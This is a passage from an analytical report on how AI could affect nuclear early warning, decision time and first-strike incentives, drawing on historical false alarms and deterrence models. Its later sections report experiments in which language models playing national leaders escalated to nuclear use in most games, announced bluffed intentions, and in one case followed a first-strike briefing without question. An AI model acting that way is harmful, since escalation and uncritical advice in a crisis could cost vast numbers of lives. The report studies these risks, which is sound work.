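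Estimates of how long the president would have to decide whether to launch vary. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best and notes that nobody can call back a launch order if the alarm is false. Andrew Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites at most 12 minutes. The time available depends partly on how long it takes to carry out the order, which *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) puts at 5 to 15 minutes.

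Missiles launched from submarines leave leaders much less time. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to report a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The warning was false, because a radar had picked up a rocket in orbit. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

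### Where AI could add minutes and a rival could remove them

Better sensors have given leaders more warning time in the past. In the early 1960s, US radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Later, satellites that detect missile exhaust raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

McDonnell and colleagues describe how AI might give leaders more time to judge a warning. It could assess an attack faster, draw up options and compare their consequences, and speed up the delivery of orders to the launch crews. The table shows how this could change the time available for a decision, assuming that AI saves three minutes before the president's briefing ends and two after the decision. The first row follows Blair's schedule, and the submarine rows assume a flight time of 12 minutes.

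| Case | First warhead lands | Assessing the attack and briefing the president | Sending the order and firing all the missiles | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, no AI | 27 min | 10 min | 10 min | 7 min |
| Long-range missiles, AI saves five minutes | 27 min | 7 min | 8 min | 12 min |
| Submarine missiles, no AI | 12 min | 10 min | 10 min | None (8 min short) |
| Submarine missiles, AI saves five minutes | 12 min | 7 min | 8 min | None (3 min short) |

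Five extra minutes is a large gain when the attack comes from long-range missiles. If the missiles come from submarines, there still isn't time to fire every land-based missile, even with the extra five minutes and a president who decides instantly.

AI can't make radars detect missiles that are still below the horizon. If it speeds up the briefing, the president starts deliberating at minute 7 instead of minute 10, but radar data still arrives between minutes 10 and 15. During those three extra minutes, the only evidence is from satellites.

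A rival could shorten the flight further by firing submarine missiles on low, fast paths. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that these missiles could arrive in about the time that bombers need to escape or land-based missiles need to launch. They thought missiles of the time could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometers, but that hitting hardened targets would require warheads that can maneuver. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight. Software that detects the faint traces of these cruise missiles might therefore help more than software that gives warning of a ballistic missile a minute sooner.

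Rivals can also shorten each other's decision time without new missiles. McDonnell and colleagues warn of a "downward spiral" in which the United States, Russia and China each adopt AI to act faster, leaving the others less time to think. In one of their examples, a leader hears that a single nuclear base is under attack. The leader believes the enemy's AI-enabled weapons could disarm the country within minutes, and so orders a nuclear response before learning whether anything else has been hit.

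Signs of military preparation can warn leaders before a launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior US officials learned of Soviet forces in Cuba at least 36 hours after a spy plane had photographed them. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could have shortened that delay. But preparations are harder to interpret than a launch. China's large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, for example, could have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) argues that AI can flag such activity in seconds but does much less to help leaders judge more quickly what it means.

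Leaders gain the most time from having submarines they trust to survive an attack, not from software. They can then wait for the facts, because the deadline at minute 17 matters only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before they can be destroyed. Andrew Brown proposes that the president order the military to plan on waiting days or longer before retaliating with nuclear weapons. IDA, a research center that advises the Pentagon, agrees that a president can always wait for more information, but warns that waiting could sometimes leave the United States worse off.

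### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites detected what looked like a missile launch in the United States, soon followed by what looked like four more. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that he was right at 50-50, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

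The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields in Montana and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

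Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. Radar operators had seen nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because Soviet radars could detect incoming warheads only about 15 minutes before impact. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so easily that he found it suspicious.

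Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that Petrov alone is unlikely to have prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Podvig said false alarms were fairly common, and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on their territory. He still thinks it took courage to contradict a system the Soviet military was so proud of.

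The case shows that many checks add little if they all examine the same data. It involved no machine learning, so it doesn't show how a modern AI system would have behaved. An AI system trained on earlier satellite images could have made the same mistake, because the satellites were new and nobody had recorded such a reflection. Petrov's rule about five missiles would be easy to write into software, but it could be wrong, since an attacker might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

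The case is also weak evidence that people reliably catch such errors. Petrov believed any of his colleagues would have reported an attack. Rather than rely on finding more officers like him, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one would always be free of reflections.

### Why most alarms would be false

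Like launchers among trucks, nuclear attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%

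Over ten million days, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 day in 100,000 would leave 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. Detecting 99.9 percent of attacks instead of 99 percent would barely change that share.

People easily mistake a detector's accuracy for the probability that a detection is real. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper about the search for extraterrestrial signals, uses almost the same numbers. Someone who knows that a detector is right 99.9 percent of the time may conclude that a detection is 99.9 percent certain to be real, when the probability is about 1 percent.

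The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | Chance an alarm is real, with false alarms on 1 day in 1,000 | Same, with false alarms on 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.9% |

The first column is the leader's own estimate, which no sensor can measure. A crisis could raise it a hundredfold within days, so an alarm that would almost certainly have been false last week would now have an even chance of being real. But a crisis also brings more exercises, jamming and missile movements that software could mistake for an attack. If the false-alarm rate also rises a hundredfold, the chance that an alarm is real falls back to 1 percent.

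American experience suggests that 1 false alarm in 1,000 days is optimistic. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US officers held 148 conferences because their displays seemed to show a possible attack, according to Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* Five of the alarms, or about one every 110 days, went on to a higher-level "threat assessment conference", although the military had triggered one of the five itself while looking for a fault. None reached the next stage, which would have brought in the president. If the daily chance of attack is again 1 in 100,000, an alarm that reached a threat assessment conference would be real about 0.1 percent of the time.

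A second sensor can help more than a better first one. If two independent sensors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and both report an attack, the attack is real about 91 percent of the time. But that figure drops to about 9 percent if whatever fools the first sensor also fools the second 10 percent of the time.

Independent sensors exposed two of the American false alarms. On November 9, 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. On June 3, 1980, a failed 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in routine messages, so screens showed first 2 and then 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. In both cases, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw data from the satellites and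 radars, which showed no attack.

### Why nobody can verify the error rates

A warning system's false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is nearly impossible to demonstrate. To be 95 percent confident that the system raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, its operators would have to run it for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without one. To show with the same confidence that it detects at least 99 percent of attacks, it would have to detect 299 in a row, and no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack on which to test it.

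Some useful data exist. Countries test missiles often, and US crews routinely assess foreign launches, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had collected more than 15 years of records of natural events that its satellites could mistake for launches. Software trained on such data could probably recognize a single launch or a sunlit cloud very well. But the data don't show what hundreds of missiles would look like while an enemy was jamming the sensors.

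Horowitz expects developers to fill this gap with simulated attacks. But a simulation includes only the problems its developers thought of, and before 1983 the designers of the Soviet warning system hadn't thought of sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is even less data on how crises unfold. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of software that has learned from peacetime data to treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands, a cyberattack might instead be a step down from bombing.

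### The case for AI in early warning

Leaders may still be better off with AI than without it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarizes the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks because it can process large amounts of data quickly. Missed attacks matter because a rival that expects its attack to go unnoticed has less reason to fear retaliation. In Horowitz's more hopeful scenario, recognizing a launch faster would "buy back time" and let leaders reason more slowly and carefully.

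AI could also reduce the load on warning crews. Besides the 148 conferences about possible attacks, crews held 3,703 routine ones, more than six a day. Software could clear many of the routine cases and continuously compare the screens with the raw data. Such a program would probably have flagged the errors of November 1979 and June 1980 within seconds.

People make serious mistakes too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command accidentally sent a practice launch order as a real one.

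War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could lower nuclear risk if its speed and precision are combined with flexible human judgment. The main difficulty is keeping that judgment independent.

### How AI could make warnings worse

Automation bias can remove most of the value of a human check. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, a warning has a 1 percent chance of being real before officers review it, and the officers never dismiss a real attack. If they recognize 90 percent of false alarms, a warning that passes their review has a 9 percent chance of being real. If they come to trust the software and recognize only 10 percent, the chance stays at about 1 percent, even though they still review every warning.

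Horowitz worries that countries might cut the number of watch officers or that a future Petrov might defer to the machine. McDonnell and colleagues add that people who rely on software for years may lose the skill to notice when it fails. The evidence so far comes from conventional weapons, and Messmer points to the US Patriot air defense system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were operating it.

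An opponent could also try to deceive the software. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects attempts to manipulate the signs that analysts watch for, including fake recordings of leaders. A third party might send the false signals to try to start a war between two rivals.

Errors can spread when one program's output feeds another. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a program that wrongly flags routine changes in an enemy's troop and missile movements as important. A second program combines that output with other reports and warns leaders of a possible attack. To the leaders, the warning looks like a conclusion from many sources. In another of their examples, a technical fault cuts off a command post from several sensors, and the software classifies the silence as an attack.

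A leader can misunderstand the answer even to a question in plain language. If the leader asks whether an attack is "likely", the program might answer yes because it estimates the chance at 51 percent. The leader might then think an attack is nearly certain.

A faster decision process gives the president more time to judge a warning only if nobody makes the deadline earlier. As in conventional targeting, militaries could instead use the time AI saves to act sooner. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of a warning as a trade-off in which waiting reduces the risk of a false alert but leaves less time to respond. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to people.

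Horowitz doubts that militaries would be reckless with early warning, because they want their systems to work, test them heavily, and don't like giving up control of nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that any military will soon remove people from the process. They are less reassuring about automation bias, because people can come to trust a machine too much without deciding to.

The safest way to use AI in early warning seems to be as an extra check, with software that can flag a mismatch between sensors but can't declare an attack by itself. The software could still wrongly label a real attack a false alarm and lead officers to dismiss it, so they would have to treat its output as one more piece of evidence.

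### Is human approval enough?

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the launch decision. The US and Chinese presidents agreed on this in November 2024. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, welcomes such promises but thinks they cover the easier part of the problem.

Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control from the systems that support it, known as NC3, which people often conflate. In the narrow sense, command and control is the president's exercise of authority, including planning, monitoring the situation, deciding and directing the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the NC3 systems that carry this out. A ban on letting AI order a launch applies to one decision at the end of this process and doesn't restrict the use of AI in the rest.

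Many systems outside the process feed into it. Maven's image recognition might identify a missile unit leaving its base, and a language model might summarize intelligence reports about the unit. An analyst might then use both in an assessment for the president, who might not know that AI had shaped it. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that no nuclear-armed state was known to be planning to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but that the use of AI in these outside systems was "all but certain".

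Requiring the president's approval is then a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If software has chosen which signals to report, estimated how likely an attack is and drafted the options, a president with seven minutes can do little except accept or reject the result. To reject it, the president would need some evidence that it was wrong, and the software may have filtered out that evidence as noise.

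Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study now how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, because there may be no time to do so in a crisis. Disclosure would give a president reason to be cautious, but not an independent check on the assessment. In 1980, officers could get that by checking the raw sensor data instead of relying on the faulty computer. A modern warning center could keep that option by training some officers to read the data without AI and giving them a direct line to the conference.

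## Does speed make striking first more tempting in a crisis?

Faster operations make a first strike more tempting when they let an attacker destroy more of its rival's weapons, or when they make leaders fear that the rival is about to strike. If both sides trust their forces to survive an attack, speed gives neither a good reason to hurry. In simulated crises, one language model escalated much further when it faced defeat at a deadline, but such games are weak evidence of how real governments would behave.

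### When waiting looks worse than attacking

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into war. His example was a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but each might shoot first for fear that the other will, and both know this.

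Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how likely an attack has to seem before striking first looks better than waiting. Give peace a cost of zero, striking first a cost of F and being struck first a cost of S. If a leader puts the chance of being attacked at q, waiting costs q × S on average. Waiting is therefore worse than striking once

q > F / S

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose S is 100. If a leader who struck first would suffer a loss of 80 from retaliation, they would have to think an attack more than 80 percent likely before striking. If better tracking reduces that loss to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

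Even an imperfect strike could lower the threshold that far. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and each surviving warhead destroys a tenth of whatever is left. Fifteen surviving warheads would do 79 points of damage, and three or four would do about 30. To get from the first outcome to the second, the attacker would have to go from destroying 85 percent of the launchers to destroying about 97 percent.

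Even 30 percent is far above the chance of attack that any leader would assume on an ordinary day, so the fall matters mainly in a crisis. The model counts only damage to the leader's own side and allows only two choices, though a real leader could also send out launchers or phone the other capital.

### How AI could move the threshold

AI could raise or lower F and S, depending on who has it and what it does. If a state is losing a conventional war, waiting also harms it even if no nuclear attack comes. If that harm is W, and W is smaller than F, the threshold becomes (F − W) / (S − W).

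| Situation | F | S | W | Attack must seem more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| AI finds more of the rival's launchers | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30% |
| The rival responds with decoys and earlier dispersal | 70 | 100 | 0 | 70% |
| The rival's AI finds more of this state's launchers | 80 | 120 | 0 | 67% |
| AI helps the rival's weapons stay hidden | 95 | 100 | 0 | 95% |
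| This state is losing a conventional war | 80 | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| It is losing, and AI has found more of the rival's launchers | 30 | 100 | 50 | No threshold: striking looks better even if no attack is expected |

When one state gets better at tracking, its own F falls and its rival's S rises, so both states' thresholds fall. The rival also has more reason to expect an attack, which raises its q.

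Ellsberg's example was a plan to put slow, unprotected US missiles in Europe. They would have made a US first strike more effective, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to US retaliation. Ellsberg concluded that they might make a Soviet attack more likely. A tracking network that works well only until someone shoots down its satellites would have much the same drawback.

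AI could also change q directly. A false alarm, such as software mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack, would raise it, while software that shows a rival's launchers still in their garages would lower it.

Leaders act on their estimates of F and S, which can be badly wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that before the First World War, many leaders thought railways and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker. This belief helped drive the rush to war in 1914, but the technologies turned out to favor the defender. Overestimating the power of AI-enabled attack could lower the threshold in the same way, even if the launchers were still well hidden.

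### Does mutual fear really spiral?

Schelling's answer was partly reassuring. In a version of the paper published as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) analyzes a game between two players who can each attack or hold back. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and attacking at the same time 0. Each player also has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through a mistake or irrationality.

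If that chance is 20 percent for each player, choosing to hold back is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so both hold back. Each knows that the other's 20 percent isn't enough to justify an attack, so neither has a further reason to fear the other. But if the chance rises above 50 percent for even one player, both attack at once. Between calculating players, fear therefore affects choices only once it crosses a limit, rather than building up gradually.

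That limit is 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. If new technology raised h from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. Better weapons alone could therefore make the relationship between two states unstable, even if the risk of accidents stayed the same.

A player can raise the limit again by making its own surprise attack less likely to work. If an attack achieves surprise only half the time, its value falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the limit goes back up to 55 percent. Schelling concluded that a state might benefit from paying for its enemy's warning system. For the same reason, AI that gives a rival earlier and more reliable warning can make both states safer.

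Nervous people behave differently from Schelling's calculating players. If fear itself makes each side more likely to attack, seeing the other side's fear can make each side more frightened. Suppose each side's chance of attacking starts at 5 percent, and after each exchange of moves it becomes 5 percent plus nine-tenths of the other side's previous chance. The chance passes 30 percent after eight exchanges and then levels off near 50 percent.

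If an exchange takes six hours, the two sides reach 30 percent in two days. If AI-assisted intelligence and planning cut an exchange to ten minutes, they reach it in 80 minutes. If the threshold is 80 percent, they never reach it at any speed. In this example, faster exchanges leave diplomats less time to calm things down, but whether fear alone can ever justify an attack depends on how survivable the weapons are.

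### Fear of losing the weapons

The most direct route to escalation is a state's fear that it will lose its weapons unless it uses them soon. Ellsberg warned that if one side's retaliatory force were extremely vulnerable, the other might rationally attack on "highly ambiguous" signs, the kind any warning system occasionally produces. Faster tracking could create this vulnerability within hours, for example if an attacker found most of a state's mobile launchers before they left their bases.

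But a state that fears losing its weapons doesn't necessarily gain by firing them. A small nuclear power that attacked the United States would leave most of the US arsenal intact, so striking first might be nearly as bad for it as being struck first, and its threshold would be close to 100 percent. Firing a few weapons to frighten the attacker into stopping could still look attractive, but this works only if the attacker doesn't retaliate in full.

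A state has more reason to strike first if it could destroy much of its opponent's force and would lose much of its own by waiting. The danger is greatest when both states are in this position.

### A conventional war that moves too fast

Nuclear-armed states could also reach this point without either planning to. In a fast conventional war, one side might strike radars, headquarters and missile bases to win air superiority, and the other might not be able to tell whether the strikes were aimed at its nuclear force. AI-supported targeting would let the attacker hit more of these sites before political leaders could settle what each strike was meant to achieve.

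Time for discussion has mattered in past crises. President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 recorded hours deliberating during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to AI Frontiers, they proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. Leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and a war that destroyed much of a nuclear force in two days would leave them little time to reconsider.

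AI Frontiers argues that the greatest danger comes from hypersonic glide weapons, which use software to maneuver around sensors and could leave less than ten minutes to make a decision. The concern is reasonable, but missiles fired from submarines close to shore have posed a similar problem for decades.

A fast war can also make peace look worse, as in the rows of the table where W is 50. A leader who expects to lose the army or the government within days has less to lose by using nuclear weapons. This could make striking first more tempting even if nobody had attacked the nuclear force.

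In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) found less alarm among experts at a Washington workshop. Participants considered how to respond to a large attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, and rejected using a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics. Kunertova concluded that using AI doesn't by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that the target, the damage and the number of casualties matter more.

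Kunertova still expects speed to increase the risk of error and recommends that NATO delegate some command authority in advance for situations that leave little time. Delegation would reduce the risk of paralysis, but officers below the top political level would then make some choices about escalation.

### Automated systems reacting to each other

In a third route, machines respond to each other before anyone has decided to fight. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, give the examples of underwater or aerial drones whose encounters escalate and software that automatically responds to a cyberattack. Each side might have approved the rules for its own machines in peacetime without knowing how they would interact with the other side's.

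The usual comparison for interactions between rival military software is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. The market recovered, but a military loss such as a sunk ship can't be reversed. States also can't test these interactions beforehand, because none will show its rival how its software behaves. AI Frontiers notes that the first real test may come in a live confrontation.

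The aftermath could be as dangerous as the exchange itself. Kunertova notes that it can be hard to tell whether a complex system malfunctioned or an opponent interfered with it. A leader who learns that drones have destroyed a patrol ship may have to decide how to respond before engineers can explain what happened.

This route could start a conventional war or convince leaders that an attack had begun, but someone would still have to choose to use nuclear weapons. Automated systems near missile submarines or early-warning radars would therefore be much more dangerous than those defending a supply base.

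### Why leaders may still choose to wait

Political leaders rarely give up important decisions voluntarily. AI Frontiers argues that neither elected leaders nor dictators would hand nuclear decisions to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military found no requests for a system that would make nuclear decisions.

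This is a good argument against an AI that launches on its own. It offers less reassurance about first strikes, because a leader who keeps full control can still choose to attack. AI Frontiers similarly argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war but is making people more likely to start one.

Survivable forces give leaders a more reliable reason to wait. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wrote that a force able to survive an attack was perhaps the most important requirement, partly because it guards against pre-emption and false alarms. Ellsberg recommended submarines, hardened or mobile missiles, and bombers kept in the air, so long as they didn't greatly improve their owner's ability to strike first. If being struck first is no worse than striking first, the threshold for striking first reaches 100 percent, and a leader has no reason to attack even when certain that the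 enemy will.

If Horowitz is right that such forces also make states more careful with AI, the states with the weakest forces may be the most tempted to automate. Horowitz also expects automation bias to decline as militaries gain experience, but they may go through a period of overconfidence first.

A leader might want to give up some control in one situation, when doing so makes a threat more believable. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other driver to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more believable for the same reason, since the system would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal.

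### Language models under a deadline

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports the most publicized experiment on AI and nuclear escalation. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each also announced an intention, which could be a bluff. Once a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would escalate it further, and only that side would know it was an accident.

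At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, mostly in limited strikes on military targets. None of the models chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, while twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, used nuclear weapons in every game, and won six of eight against the other models. Claude threatened cities about as readily in both groups, but it won six of six games without a deadline and two of six with one.

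Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents pushed lesser choices to the top of the scale. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn.

### What the deadline games can't show

Payne's deadlines counted turns rather than minutes, and the models didn't have to decide any faster. The games therefore tested how models respond to approaching defeat (W in the threshold formula) more than how they respond to speed. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines can't be fully separated from those of the scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included threats to the government's survival.

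The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and in games with a deadline, the side with more territory on the last turn won. A player about to lose could gain from a last-minute nuclear strike without facing the consequences, because the game then ended, whereas a real president would still have to govern the country afterward.

The instructions for the scenario in which Gemini chose full nuclear war came close to telling players to strike first. They said that "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the threshold model, that means a low F, a high S and a high chance of attack. Gemini's choice shows that a language model may act on such a briefing without questioning it, which would matter if a real briefing were wrong. The model might not reach the same conclusion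 from ambiguous evidence.

Payne doesn't suggest that language models should make nuclear decisions, and calls 21 games too few for statistical confidence in every finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the three models with newer ones, which may behave differently. The games still offer a lesson for testing, because a model that seemed restrained in one set became aggressive in another. A few calm scenarios therefore wouldn't show that an AI adviser is safe to use in a crisis.

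### Eight models, one decision at a time

A much larger test in August 2026 found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added framing sentences to some versions. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

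In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its responses. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

Part of the gap between this and Payne's 95 percent comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's players provoking each other and from the rewards for escalation. GPT-5.2 took part in both tests, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap.

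The benchmark had no deadlines, but Jensen and colleagues tested appeals to fear by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country the models were advising made a larger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear doctrines.

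The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model once, in a hurry, might have gotten different advice by asking again. Asking several times would reveal this inconsistency, but not an error the model made every time.

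Jensen and colleagues didn't include an option to ask for more information, which is often what a leader facing an ambiguous warning should do. They also had no human answers for comparison, and an expert panel might disagree as much as the models did. Newer versions have replaced at least the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the test.

An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts and changed their responses when the scenario changed. The simulation had no nuclear options, so it provides little evidence about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

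### Experiments with people

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the steering-wheel argument in three experiments, using their scenario of a Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants first read a vague Russian warning against NATO missile or air strikes, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO carried them out, with either President Putin or an automated system in control. The first two experiments used members of the British public, about 800 in September 2023 and 1,060 in February 2024. The third used 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

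In the first experiment, 35 percent of members of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Automation raised the public's estimate further, but had no statistically significant effect on that of members of parliament. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 38.5 percent with Putin in control and 39.1 percent with a machine in control. Even so, members of parliament were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat.

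The surveys measured willingness to back down, not willingness to strike first, but one result bears on pre-emption. In the first experiment, the public thought an automated system was over 13 percentage points more likely to fire by mistake. If this raised a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 20 to 33 percent, it would be enough to trigger a first strike by a leader whose threshold was 30 percent, but far from enough for one whose threshold was 80 percent. An automated threat could therefore frighten one opponent into giving way and another into attacking. However, members of parliament saw no significant difference in accident risk, and answering a survey in peacetime is very different from facing a real threat.

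War games come closer to a real crisis because players have to act, usually after arguing with their teammates. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of them with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, some teams had a cyber weapon that exploited a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with such a weapon also launched a nuclear attack.

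In the threshold model, the cyber weapon lowers F, because an opponent that can't send launch orders may be unable to retaliate. The games suggest that some experienced people would exploit such an advantage, which is worrying if AI makes it easier to find the flaws that such weapons rely on. But at least 79 percent of the groups with the weapon in that scenario didn't launch a nuclear attack. The players also knew that nobody would die, and an actual president might trust an untested cyber weapon much less than a player trusts the rules of a game.

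## How are nuclear-armed states responding?

Nuclear-armed states are responding to AI mainly by adding weapons and improving their warning systems, and no state is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, partly because it fears that the United States could find and destroy its missiles, though the expansion began before AI was a serious part of that fear. Leaders have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they haven't agreed to slow anything down, and none of their promises includes a way to verify compliance.

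### Do confident states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz argues that states which trust their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. AI offers speed and endurance, but it can also fail in new ways. A state that expects its submarines to survive an attack gains little from the speed, so it has no reason to risk those failures, while a state that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour might accept the risk. Horowitz therefore thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than the United States.

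The type of government could also affect how much a state relies on AI. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, so they may prefer machines, which can't join a coup. The state of the technology could matter too, because software is most dangerous when it is good enough to impress a military but still unreliable. After some accidents, a military can instead trust the software too little. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading guns although repeating rifles already worked. A warning crew with the same attitude might ignore software that had correctly spotted a false alarm.

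The thesis is hard to test because governments don't disclose how much they trust their own deterrents, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. The best test for now is to compare what the thesis predicts with what each state has built and promised.

### What Chinese military researchers fear

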